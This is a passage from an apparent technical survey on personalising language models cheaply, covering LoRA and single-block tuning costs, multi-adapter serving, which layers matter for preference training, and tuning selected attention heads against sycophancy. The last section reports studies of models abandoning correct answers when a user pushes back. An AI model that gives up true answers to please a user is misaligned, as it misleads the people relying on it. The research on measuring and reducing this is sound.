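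For surgical fine-tuning, the cost depends on where the tuned block is. Let one unit be the cost of running the input forwards through one block. Full fine-tuning of 32 blocks costs $3 \times 32 = 96$ units. If only block $k$ changes, the program still runs all 32 blocks forwards. It then passes the gradient back through blocks 32 to $k$, which takes $33 - k$ units, and computes weight gradients for one block:

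$$\frac{32 + (33 - k) + 1}{96} .$$

Training only the last block takes $34/96$, or 35%, of the compute of full fine-tuning. Training only block 16 takes 52%, and training only the first block takes 68%, slightly more than LoRA on the whole model. The first block takes more compute because its gradient depends on how a change in its output would affect every later block. Including the large output matrix raises the last block's figure to about 38% and barely affects the first block's.

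Tuning only the last block can save more compute, because the first 31 blocks never change and so always give the same output for each training example. A program could compute that output once, store it, and start every later pass at the last block. Storing it for 200,000 tokens of a user's text would take about 1.6 GB. Each later pass would take about 8% of the compute of a full fine-tuning pass, most of it in the output matrix. Applying LoRA only to the last block would allow the same saving.

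Training time doesn't follow these counts exactly. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that LoRA cut training time by about 25%, less than the predicted third. *Aletheia* applies LoRA to only half of the layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the time for 200 steps by 27% compared with LoRA on every layer, from 129.9 to 95.2 seconds. By arithmetic alone, the saving should be almost nothing, because rank-16 LoRA adds less than 1% to the matrix arithmetic. One likely explanation is that LoRA's many small operations take far more time than their arithmetic suggests. Another is that the lowest selected layer was some way up the stack, so the backward pass could stop early. The faster version also learned less. Even with 25% more steps to use up the saved time, its loss on unseen examples was 0.716, compared with 0.648 for LoRA on every layer.

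A provider can also train several users' adapters at once. *ALTO* (2026) combines the users' examples into one batch for the frozen matrices, then computes each adapter's correction only for its own examples. The arithmetic per example stays the same, but the larger batch uses the hardware more efficiently.

### Storage for one user and for a million

After training, a provider can discard the optimiser state and gradients and keep only the weights that changed. At 2 bytes per weight, the rank-16 adapter takes 84 MB, one tuned block takes 436 MB and a fully fine-tuned model takes 16.1 GB. For a million users, the totals are 84, 436 and about 16,000 terabytes. LoRA and surgical fine-tuning also need one copy of the shared model, but its 16 GB is negligible at this scale.

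Real adapters are close to this example. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 7,051 public LoRA adapters for seven popular models. The median rank was 16, and three quarters of the adapters covered all seven matrices in a block. The median file for a model with 8 billion weights was 160 MiB, the size of 42 million weights stored at 4 bytes each.

A rank-1 adapter, which should be large enough for most individual users, takes about 5 MB, so a million of them take about 5 TB. Some methods share most of the adapter between users and store as few as eight numbers for each user.

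### Serving many adapters from one model

Neither a merged adapter nor a tuned block adds delay, since both leave the model the same size. But if a hundred people use the service at once, each with a personalised model, it needs a hundred 16 GB copies or a server that keeps switching between them. Merging can also lose information when the model's weights are stored at low precision. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *EpiLoRA* that rounding erases any change smaller than half the gap between two permitted values.

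Separate merged copies of a model waste processor capacity as well as memory. To generate one token, a processor has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory, and for a single user this takes longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore process many requests in one batch, so that reading the weights once produces a token for every user in the batch. Requests for different merged models can't share a batch. *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* (Robinson, Saupe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five customers who each use 10% of a dedicated graphics processor. With a shared base model and separate adapters, one processor could serve all five.

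To do this, the server keeps $A$ and $B$ apart from the frozen matrix. If request $i$ comes from user $u(i)$, the layer computes

$$h_i = W_0x_i + \frac{\alpha}{r}B_{u(i)}A_{u(i)}x_i .$$

The first term uses the same matrix for every request, so one large multiplication handles the whole batch, but the matrices in the second term differ between users. Punica (2023) introduced a graphics processor program that groups requests by adapter and computes all the corrections together. *S-LoRA* (2023) extended the approach to thousands of adapters on one machine. It keeps them all in main memory and copies the active ones to the graphics processor, where they share a pool of memory with the stored keys and values of each conversation.

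Current software works in much the same way. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, can load adapters while it runs and removes the least recently used ones when space runs out. According to its *LoRA Serving* documentation, SGLang uses techniques from Punica and S-LoRA and limits each batch to eight different adapters by default. According to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), each server at a cloud provider typically runs one base model and fetches adapters from ordinary memory on demand.

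### How much speed does sharing cost?

Tran and Yu measured how much separate adapters slow down Qwen3-8B, a model about the same size as Llama-3.1-8B, on an Nvidia H100 processor. Without adapters, vLLM produced 10,663 tokens per second over a large set of requests, and a merged adapter should run at the same speed. One separate rank-64 adapter reduced the speed by 28%, and 32 adapters reduced it by 54%, to about 4,900 tokens per second. That slowdown is still worth accepting if the alternative is 32 copies of the model, which wouldn't fit on the processor.

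Most of the delay comes from starting and coordinating small operations. In a single-user test on the H100, the adapter's steps took about 13 microseconds per matrix, although reading $A$ and $B$ from memory takes only about one. Tran and Yu's system, EpiLoRA, computes $Ax$ while the processor is still reading $W_0$, and adds the correction just before it writes the result. This cut the extra time per token for a single user of Qwen3-8B from 52% to 9%. The gain was smaller with many users. On Llama-3.1-8B with 32 adapters, EpiLoRA produced 6,320 tokens per second, compared with 6,260 for a carefully tuned vLLM.

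The number of different adapters in a batch affects speed more than the number of requests. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the batch at 256 requests on an H100 and raised the number of adapters from 8 to 128. The time for each step rose from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds with Mistral-7B, and from 21.9 to 48.8 with a smaller Llama model. Much of this increase was avoidable, because vLLM reserved enough work slots for each adapter to handle the whole batch, even if only two requests used it. Matching the slots to the requests more than doubled throughput at 128 adapters without skipping any of the adapters' work.

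Software improvements have made a similar difference for mixture-of-experts models. Robinson and colleagues served GPT-OSS 20B with eight rank-32 adapters. Their first version took ten times as long as the base model to produce its first token, mainly because it kept recompiling the same program. After they fixed this and tuned the settings, it took 124 milliseconds to produce its first token and then generated 171 tokens per second.

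None of these tests comes close to a million users. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 serving systems and found that the median main experiment used 20 adapters, and only ten systems reported any test with 1,000 or more. One platform has a catalogue of a million adapter versions, but its serving tests loaded only 64. Requests may also be spread more evenly across personal adapters. Kliukovkin cites a provider with more than 1,000 adapters for one model, where the top five receive over 70% of the requests, so servers can keep those adapters loaded and batch their requests together. A personal adapter serves one person, so a batch of 256 requests might need nearly 256 adapters, the situation that slowed vLLM down most.

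### Why tuned layers are harder to share

A server could also share the 31 untouched blocks of a model between users and give each user their own version of the remaining one. But each user's tuned block replaces the original instead of adding a small correction to it, so the processor has to read and multiply by all 218 million of that user's weights for every token. For a batch of 32 users, it reads 14 GB of personal weights at each step, almost as much as the 16 GB base model, compared with 2.7 GB for rank-16 adapters. The personal blocks also take up 14 GB of the processor's memory, leaving less room for conversations.

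Software is another obstacle, because the features that vLLM and SGLang document for serving many users are designed for adapters. A provider would probably have to write its own code for swapping blocks. The nearest existing approach stores a compressed version of the difference between a tuned model and the original. Kliukovkin describes DeltaZip, which serves these differences alongside one shared base model, but the compression makes its outputs approximate.

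Tuning only the last block does let users share more stored computation. Providers often put the same long instructions at the start of every conversation, and a server can save time by storing the keys and values for that text and reusing them. Kliukovkin notes that keys and values computed with one adapter are generally invalid with another, because each adapter changes the vectors they are computed from. If only the last block differs between users, the keys and values from the first 31 blocks remain valid for everyone. LoRA restricted to the last block would have the same advantage, with a far smaller file for each user.

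## Can the parts of a model that matter for alignment be found?

Tuning only the last block saves the most compute and lets users share the most stored keys and values, but it seems to be a poor choice for preference training. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) trained a single block of Llama-3.1-8B on preference pairs. Training the bottom block gave a win rate of 14.94%, compared with only 4.03% for the top block. Other researchers place preferences in the middle layers, or find that the top layers change most. Some of this disagreement is real, but much of it arises because the studies measure different things.

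### Six ways to rank layers

Activation patching compares an aligned model with the base model it came from. A researcher runs both on the same text, copies the hidden state after layer $\ell$ from the aligned model into the base model, and lets the base model finish the computation. The usual score is the change in

$$\Delta = \log p(y^+ \mid q) - \log p(y^- \mid q),$$

which is how strongly the model favours the preferred answer $y^+$ over the rejected answer $y^-$. The hidden state is the residual stream, so it includes everything that the lower layers have added. If the copy covers every position in the text, the patched model computes

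$$f^{\text{base}}_{>\ell}\left(f^{\text{aligned}}_{\le \ell}(q)\right),$$

that is, the aligned model's layers up to $\ell$ followed by the base model's layers above. A large effect at layer 8 could therefore come from changed weights in any layer up to 8. Layer swapping is more specific, because it replaces the weights of one group of layers and leaves the layers below it alone.

Another approach is to measure how far each layer's weights moved during training. This is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how much those movements changed the model's output. Suppose a model outputs $10w_1 + w_2$, both weights start at 1, and training has to raise the output from 11 to 13. Adam takes steps of roughly equal size for both weights, so each rises by about 0.18, but $w_1$ produces ten times as much of the change in output.

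Researchers can also compare the vectors that layers produce. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its simplest form takes two sets of vectors for the same inputs, stacks them as the rows of $X$ and $Y$, subtracts the averages and computes

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The result is 1 if one set is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and lower if the inputs are arranged differently. One can compare a layer before and after fine-tuning, or compare its input with its output in a single model.

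Gradient size, which the relative gradient norm is based on, doesn't need an aligned model. Nor does ablation, which removes a layer's contribution and measures the damage. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) combines ablation with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. If $v(S)$ is the model's performance with only the layers in $S$ active, then layer $i$ out of $n$ gets

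$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

which is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the layers. A model with 32 layers has over four billion subsets, so the study estimates the values from a sample. It finds a few "cornerstone" layers that behave differently from the rest, and suggests that they handle some fundamental task. But a layer can be essential for producing sensible text and still be a bad place to store a user's preferences.

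The last method is to train each part in turn and test the resulting models, as Lee and colleagues did with image classifiers. Of the six methods, only this one directly measures the effect of fine-tuning each part, which is what someone choosing layers needs to know.

### Middle, top and bottom

Some of the evidence that the middle layers matter for alignment comes from *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025). Chaudhury patched activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base version, using 80 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the effect was concentrated around layer 8 of 16. Chaudhury also tried to predict the patching effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer, using LASSO, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient.

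This is weak evidence that layer 8 itself is special. The study covers one small model pair, and the coefficient was negative (−0.18), so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. The small effect of patching the late layers is also odd, because copying the whole hidden state after the last layer should make the base model answer almost exactly like the aligned one.

Chaudhury also reports that the four strongest components of the aligned model's activations reproduced the whole effect (161.6, against 160.3 for all components), and concludes that alignment is low-rank. That would support using LoRA. However, the components describe the aligned model's activations, not the difference between the two models. A few strong directions often dominate a language model's activations anyway, so the result gives little evidence about the rank of the change that alignment made.

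The evidence for the top layers comes from Zhao and colleagues, who compared base models with versions given only supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo2-32B, the CKA between the two versions was above 0.98 in each of the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. In OLMo2-13B, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones. The CKA result is partly expected, since the vectors near the top carry the effects of every change below them, but the weight measurements don't have this problem.

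Zhu and colleagues took models that had already had supervised fine-tuning and used DPO to train all the weights in the bottom one or three blocks, or in the top one or three, while freezing the rest. They did not look at activations or weight changes. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns give the percentage of prompts on which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer, on two benchmarks. The first column is adjusted for length because judges tend to favour long answers. MT-Bench is a score out of 10 for two-turn conversations.

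| Blocks trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.6 | 6.71 |
| Top block | 4.03 | 8.2 | 5.67 |
| Top three | 4.05 | 10.4 | 6.32 |
| Bottom block | 14.94 | 24.8 | 7.37 |
| Bottom three | 16.38 | 25.3 | 7.40 |
| All | 20.16 | 26.2 | 7.47 |

The bottom block holds under 3% of the model's weights, but training it alone gave 69% of full fine-tuning's improvement on AlpacaEval and 94% on Arena-Hard. Training only the top block gave 6% and 20%, respectively. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, with 9.49% for the bottom block and 3.52% for the top.

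The gap may be exaggerated, because all the single-block runs used the same learning rate. Training the top block lowered the MT-Bench score by a full point, which suggests that the rate was too high for it. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B at that rate gave a win rate of 12.05%, while a rate ten times lower gave 25.20%. A lower rate might have helped the top block too, though it would have to help a great deal to close a gap of eleven points. The other limitation is that neither paper trained a middle block.

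### How much do these results conflict?

These findings conflict less than their summaries suggest. Chaudhury's patch at layer 8 tests the combined effect of everything up to layer 8, so a strong result there doesn't rule out important changes in the bottom layers. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each layer moved when training could change all of them, while Zhu and colleagues measured what one part could achieve when the others were frozen. The top layers could well move furthest and still be unable to produce the behaviour by themselves.

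The bottom block may have such a large effect because changing it alters the input to every later block, including the keys and values that later tokens attend to, so the whole frozen model can respond to the change. The top block can change the answer only after nearly all the processing has happened. That might be enough to switch the answer's language, but not to determine which considerations it should include.

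In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) ran the most direct test. They used DPO on 10,000 preference pairs and applied rank-16 LoRA to the attention matrices in a window of nine consecutive layers in Qwen2.5-7B and eleven in Llama-3.1-8B. They tried eight overlapping windows per model, with three random seeds each, and compared the loss on unseen pairs. Counting layers from 0, the loss was lowest for window 13–21 of Qwen's 28 layers and window 6–16 of Llama's 32. For Llama, windows 3–13 and 9–19 were about as good, and the two deepest windows were clearly worse.

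In Llama, the best layers ran from fairly near the bottom to just past the middle. This fits reasonably well with Zhu and colleagues' success at the bottom of the same model, and with the reasoning results of Zhao and colleagues. In OLMo2-7B, the second fifth of the layers, counting from the bottom, worked best for mathematics.

The results for Qwen are harder to explain. Chen and colleagues found that training the bottom nine layers worked worst, with a loss of 0.6919. DPO loss starts at $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.6931$, because the model and its reference are initially identical, so this run had learned almost nothing. Yet Zhu, Xie and colleagues matched full DPO on a model of the same size and family by training one extra block at the very bottom.

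The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. The extra block had 222 million trainable weights, including those of an MLP layer, while Chen and colleagues trained 3.2 million weights in the attention layers only. Thinking Machines Lab found that MLP layers matter a lot for how well LoRA learns. The preference data also differed. Chen and colleagues' best window for Qwen only reduced the loss to 0.6753, so they were comparing runs that had all learned fairly little. To settle the question, someone would have to train every block of both models in the same way on the same preference pairs, with a separate learning rate search for each block.

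The studies agree that training the top of the model worked badly. Zhu and colleagues found this with preference training in both of their models, as did Chen and colleagues in their Llama model, and Zhao and colleagues found it with supervised training. The last block is probably a poor place to start when aligning a model to a user's preferences, even though it takes the fewest resources to train and serve.

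### Does finding a layer tell you where to train?

Research on editing facts gives a reason for caution. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues added noise to a language model's input, then restored the model's original hidden states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer to a factual question. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to MLP layers around the middle of the model, where the researchers then edited weights to change facts. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the tracing result for a given fact was almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

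This can happen because each layer adds its contribution to the residual stream, so the layer where a model computes something need not be the easiest place to override it. Suppose layer 15 adds 4 to the score for "Paris", and "Rome" has a score of 1. Tracing will correctly identify layer 15, but an edit that adds 5 to "Rome" will change the answer whether it is made in layer 10 or layer 20.

Later work has partly restored the case for localisation. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that edits to the components that look up a fact held up better against rephrased questions and attempts at relearning than edits to components found by tracing the output. Localisation can therefore help, but the method has to identify the right mechanism, and testing only whether the answer changed may not show the benefit.

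In fine-tuning also, the layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. The top layers changed most in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but training them worked poorly for mathematics and even worse for ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic statements. When the researchers split OLMo2-13B into ten parts and applied LoRA to one part at a time, the ToxiGen score rose from 0.450 for the bottom part to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the top.

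The layer swaps weakly supported the training results, but the differences were so small that they could easily be noise. Putting fine-tuned weights into the first or last fifth of the base OLMo2-13B lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and putting them in the middle raised it by 0.3.

In the reverse experiment, Chen and colleagues trained LoRA on every layer and then switched off parts of the finished adapter. With only the middle third of the layers switched on, the adapter kept 77% of its improvement in loss on Qwen and 65% on Llama. The bottom third alone kept 16% and 50%, and the top third alone 29% and 13%. This matches their training results well, so patching a trained adapter in this way does seem to be informative about loss.

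DPO loss was less informative about the answers. On Llama, switching off the bottom third lowered a judge's rating by 0.46 on a five-point scale, while switching off the middle third had no clear effect. This is another sign that Llama's bottom layers matter for behaviour, and that choosing layers by DPO loss could miss them.

The same problem appeared when Chen and colleagues compared complete training runs. They compared a rank-16 adapter on the middle third of the layers with one of exactly the same size spread over all the layers at rank 5 or 6. The middle version had the lower loss on both models, but on Llama, judges preferred the answers from the spread-out version, by 7.6 percentage points according to one of them. The middle version got slightly better ratings on Qwen2.5-14B, and the judges mostly couldn't separate the two on Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with ordinary rank-16 LoRA on every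 layer, the selected window was slightly worse on Llama and not clearly different on any of the three Qwen models. A blind human comparison was inconclusive, and its only annotators were the three researchers, reading Chinese translations.

### An extra layer at the bottom

Zhu and colleagues based a training method on their finding about the bottom block. They copy the first block, insert the copy in front of the original, and set the copy's two output matrices to zero. The copy initially adds nothing to the residual stream, so the model starts out unchanged, as it does with LoRA when $B$ starts at zero. They then train only the new block with DPO. According to their later paper, this gave a win rate of 25.74% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 25.20% for full fine-tuning, 24.97% for rank-128 LoRA and 22.04% for rank-8 LoRA. Training took 50 minutes, compared with 110 for LoRA and 215 for full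 fine-tuning.

The method also gives the user a control for how strongly the preferences apply. The model processes each input twice, once with the new block and once without it, and mixes the two sets of scores for the next token:

$$\text{softmax}\left[\lambda\, s_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{original}}\right].$$

On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate was 3.06% at $\lambda = 0$, 12.19% at 0.5, 20.45% at 1 and 21.99% at 1.5. A person could strengthen a preference for one conversation and weaken it for the next without retraining. This requires a second pass through the whole model and twice the memory for keys and values.

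Changing only one block still caused side effects. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 82.2% to 72.7% at $\lambda = 1$, and the score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 7.01 to 6.70. The researchers attribute the lower second-turn score to the training data, which contained only single-turn conversations. Llama's mathematics score rose slightly, so the effect on mathematics depends on the model. A change to an early layer passes through every later one, which probably makes its effects both strong and hard to contain.

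### LoRA on selected layers

Most people who choose layers for a language model still use LoRA, but leave it out of the layers that rank low. In *Aletheia*, selecting layers by their gradients cut training time by a modest 16% to 28% on ten models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights. But Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both learned less this way, even with extra steps. Qwen2.5-7B's loss on unseen examples was 0.354 with half the layers and 0.309 with all of them. Scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests stayed close, but with 200 questions or fewer per test, a real difference of two or three points would be hard to see. The study reports no comparison with a random half of the layers, so the speedup can't be credited to the gradient ranking.

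*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* does include that comparison. Its method, Adaptive-LoRA, sets the output of each attention and MLP layer to zero in turn and records how much the probability of the model's top prediction changes. A block's score is

$$I_\ell = \text{average of}\; \left|p - p^{\text{attention off}}_\ell\right| + \left|p - p^{\text{MLP off}}_\ell\right|.$$

About 30 inputs are enough for a fairly stable ranking, and the procedure takes around a minute. The table gives more of the perplexity results for the 36-layer model; lower perplexity is better.

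| Layers with LoRA | Highest-scoring | Random | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.05 | 24.62 | 21.06 | 24.86 |
| 12 | 12.32 | 16.42 | 14.06 | 15.00 |
| 20 | 9.04 | 9.84 | 9.77 | 10.33 |
| 28 | 6.97 | 7.30 | 6.55 | 8.04 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

With 12 layers, choosing by score beat random choice by 25%, the largest advantage in the experiment. Part of that may be bad luck, since the random set did worse than both the first 12 and the last 12 layers, which it didn't do with 20 or 28. The advantage over the first 12 layers was 12%. With 28 layers, taking the first ones worked better than using the scores. With all 36, every method picks the same layers, so none has an advantage. Choosing well matters when one can adapt only a few layers, but the only reason to adapt so few in this experiment was to make the adapter smaller.

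Adaptive-LoRA did better on accuracy tests. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 59.1% on eight commonsense tests with LoRA on 8 of its 28 layers, compared with 56.9% with LoRA on every layer. Larger models showed no gain. Both versions scored 82.5% on Qwen3-8B, and the smaller adapter scored 0.2 points lower on Qwen3-32B. All these runs used the same learning rate, and Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA on every layer improved from 48.5% at rank 4 to 60.4% at rank 32, which suggests that the training settings were limiting the all-layer version's accuracy.

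A ranking that takes less compute does about as well. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) scores each layer as 1 minus the CKA between its input and output, so the layers that change their input most rank highest. Applying LoRA to the top half of the layers instead of all of them raised the GSM8K score of LLaMA 2-7B from 42.9% to 47.3% and that of Mistral-7B from 69.5% to 72.8%, but lowered that of Gemma-7B from 75.1% to 74.6%. The all-layer figures come from another paper, so small gaps may reflect differences in set-up.

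Ogawa and colleagues also tested simply adapting the middle half of each model. On GSM8K this scored 45.3% on LLaMA, 72.0% on Mistral and 76.7% on Gemma, slightly worse than their method on two models and better on the third. It did much worse on a programming test with Mistral, scoring 40.6% instead of 48.2%, but otherwise this fixed rule nearly matched using measurements to choose which parts to adapt.

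Restricting an adapter to some of a model's layers is more useful for speeding up training than for shrinking the adapter. For adapters of equal size, Chen and colleagues found that adapting only the middle third of the layers shortened each training step by about 19% and reduced peak memory by about 18 GiB, because the backward pass could stop before it reached the bottom third. Applying LoRA to half the blocks would shrink the 84 MB adapter for Llama-3.1-8B to 42 MB, but halving the rank would save the same amount and still let training reach every layer.

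One fixed selection of layers may not suit every user, because the important layers vary with the data. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* identified the top seven layers for each of four instruction datasets, and these overlapped by only 39.5% on average. The overlap was 75% between two datasets with similar instructions in Chinese and English, but 27% between the Chinese instructions and the coding data.

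The ablation score and Ogawa and colleagues' similarity score depend only on the inputs and on how the untuned model processes them, not on the answers a user prefers. If two people ask the same questions, but one wants blunt criticism and the other wants encouragement, each method will choose the same layers for both. Gradients depend on the preferred answers, but they describe only the first small step of training. Unless storage is very tight, it is probably safer to give each user a low-rank adapter on every layer and let training determine how much each layer changes.

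## Does tuning only selected attention heads reduce sycophancy?

A single layer is still a large unit to train, since each layer of Llama-2-13B contains 40 attention heads and an MLP. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained only the heads that seemed to drive sycophancy, and compared this pinpoint tuning with full fine-tuning and LoRA.

Chen and colleagues studied a common form of sycophancy, in which a model answers a question correctly but gives up its answer when the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The questions came from five datasets of general knowledge, mathematics and popular misconceptions. For questions the model first answered correctly, they measured confidence, the share of cases in which it didn't admit to a mistake, and truthfulness, the share in which it kept the correct answer. Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 0.08% for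 confidence and 18.89% for truthfulness, abandoning 1,941 of its 2,393 correct answers.

### Path patching and the knockout check

To find the relevant heads, Chen and colleagues wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in the user's last message. In one the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and in the other "I do think that's right. Are you sure?"

Path patching runs the model on both conversations and saves every head's output. It then reruns the first conversation, replacing one head's output with its output from the second. The other heads keep their saved outputs from the first conversation, while the MLP layers recompute theirs. Any change in the model's next word must therefore come from that head, either directly through the residual stream or through the MLP layers.

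The measure of the effect is

$$F = \frac{s_{\text{apology}}}{s_{\text{apology}} + s_{\text{firm}}},$$

where the two terms are the model's scores for beginning its reply with "Apologies" and with "Yes", as in "Yes, I'm sure". A head's importance is the relative change in $F$, averaged over many pairs. If patching a head lowers $F$ from 0.80 to 0.76, for example, the change is −5%. The strongest head in Llama-2-13B, in layer 31, had an effect of about this size. Only around 4% of the model's 1,600 heads had a noticeable effect. The top 64 gave 46% of their attention to the user's challenge, compared with 15% for the other heads.

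Path patching tests one head at a time, so the researchers also disabled the top heads together. They replaced each head's output with its average over the conversations in which the user agreed. As they disabled more heads, the model's apology rate fell from 100% to 18%, and its accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to just over 40%.

The method can still miss important heads. It keeps all the other heads fixed, so it misses any head that works by passing information to a later one. Heads can also substitute for each other. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that disabling six sycophancy heads together had much less effect than expected from disabling each separately. Because $F$ depends on the first word of the reply, it identifies heads that start an apology, which aren't quite the same as heads that change the answer.

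### Training 64 heads

Chen and colleagues then trained the query, key, value and output weights of the top 64 heads and froze everything else. Each head has $4 \times 5120 \times 128 \approx 2.6$ million weights, so they trained 168 million, or 1.3% of the model. Their LoRA runs used rank 16, which would train about 63 million weights if applied to every attention and MLP matrix, and fewer otherwise. Pinpoint tuning therefore takes more storage than LoRA, at about 336 MB per version of the model.

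In some training examples, the assistant gives a correct answer and defends it when challenged. In others, it gives a wrong answer, then apologises and corrects it. Without the second kind, the model could learn never to back down. The questions came from the training portions of four of the five test datasets, so the tests were close to what the model had practised.

The table gives the results for Llama-2-13B. StrategyQA tests reasoning about everyday facts, and GSM8K tests mathematics.

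| Method | Confidence | Truthfulness | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.08% | 18.89% | 64.24% | 33.89% |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.55% | 84.06% | 60.92% | 25.32% |
| LoRA | 70.04% | 79.66% | 65.98% | 37.91% |
| Pinpoint tuning | 71.92% | 86.72% | 65.33% | 35.48% |
| LoRA on the 64 heads | 86.33% | 86.21% | 66.72% | 36.92% |

Every method greatly reduced sycophancy. Pinpoint tuning scored highest on truthfulness, seven points above LoRA, but LoRA did slightly better on both general tests. Applying LoRA to the selected heads combined most of the advantages. It scored by far the highest on confidence, nearly the highest on truthfulness, and well on mathematics.

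The difference between ordinary LoRA and LoRA on the 64 heads is the best evidence here for selecting heads, because both use the same kind of update. But Chen and colleagues don't report LoRA's learning rate or which matrices it covered, and either could explain a difference of this size.

Changing fewer weights does not by itself protect a model's other abilities. The researchers took the fully fine-tuned model, undid a random 98.7% of its weight changes and scaled up the rest. The resulting model scored 84.34% on truthfulness and a poor 26.91% on mathematics, both nearly the same as before.

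Separate pinpoint tuning on 64 heads related to mathematics raised the GSM8K score to 43.52%. Averaging those changes with the ones for sycophancy gave a model that scored 40.41% on GSM8K and 87.69% on truthfulness. It kept all of the gain in truthfulness but only about two thirds of the gain in mathematics.

### How much does the choice of heads matter?

Tuning 64 randomly chosen heads raised truthfulness to 74.05%, with a standard deviation of 4.73 points over five draws. Tuning the selected heads scored 12.7 points higher. The 64 random heads did nearly as well as the top 32, which scored 76.77%. Tuning only the top eight gave 37.51%.

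Truthfulness also ignores questions that the model first answered wrongly, so it can hide damage. Chen and colleagues report accuracy on all the questions, before and after the challenge, for every method except LoRA. From these figures one can estimate how often the model corrected a wrong answer. If $a$ is accuracy before the challenge, $a'$ is accuracy after it, and $T$ is truthfulness, then

$$a' = Ta + C(1-a),$$

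where $C$ is the share of wrong answers that became right.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.96% | 30.34% | 41% |
| Full fine-tuning | 34.27% | 32.12% | 5% |
| 64 random heads | 49.49% | 45.90% | 18% |
| 64 selected heads | 46.99% | 47.55% | 13% |

Full fine-tuning looks much worse by this measure. The model stuck to its correct answers but had far fewer of them, and its accuracy after the challenge was barely higher than with no training. The advantage of choosing the right heads also shrinks to less than two points of final accuracy, close to the variation between random draws (1.44 points).

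The last column shows that the pinpoint-tuned model corrected only about 13% of its wrong answers when challenged, compared with about 41% for the original model. Some of the original model's corrections were probably luck, since a model that always abandons its first choice on a multiple-choice question will sometimes land on the right one. Even so, a user with a valid objection would apparently find the tuned model harder to persuade.

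Training the most influential MLP layer along with the 64 heads didn't help much, even though MLP layers usually learn more than attention layers under LoRA. Confidence rose to 75.82%, but truthfulness fell slightly and accuracy before the challenge fell to 43.58%.

### Was full fine-tuning a fair baseline?

Full fine-tuning badly damaged Llama-2 and Mistral. Mistral-7B's StrategyQA score fell from 65.76% to 8.21%, which suggests a fault in the training settings more than an unavoidable effect of changing every weight.

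The results for Qwen support this suspicion. Full fine-tuning of Qwen-14B raised truthfulness from 43.41% to 81.32%, while the mathematics score barely changed, from 61.03% to 60.88%. Pinpoint tuning reached 86.46% on truthfulness and 59.67% on mathematics. On Qwen-72B, the two methods were less than a point apart on truthfulness, mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's earlier training made it more robust. But they fully fine-tuned the two smaller Qwen models at a tenth of the learning rate they used for Llama-2, and the 72B model at a fifth. A lower rate might have protected Llama-2 as well.

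Qwen-14B also improved without training when the prompt included a few examples of good behaviour. Its truthfulness rose to 76.80% and its accuracy after the challenge rose to 54.05%, close to the 55.18% from pinpoint tuning. Its confidence was only 7.22%, so it usually apologised and then kept its answer. The same approach did not improve Llama-2-13B.

### Opinion questions

Chen and colleagues also tested the tuned Llama-2-13B on survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research, in which the user describes their views and the model picks an answer. Before training, the model agreed with the user 83.46% of the time. Pinpoint tuning lowered this to 81.29%, and full fine-tuning to 80.73%. A fall of about two points is very small next to the gain of 68 points on the trained challenge, though the researchers count it as generalisation.

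O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, found even less transfer. They used Chen and colleagues' code to select 48 heads in two Gemma-2 models and trained them with LoRA. The smaller model's agreement fell from 91.26% to 89.81% on the language-research questions and didn't change on the other two sets. The larger model's agreement fell by no more than 0.3 points on any set and rose slightly on philosophy.

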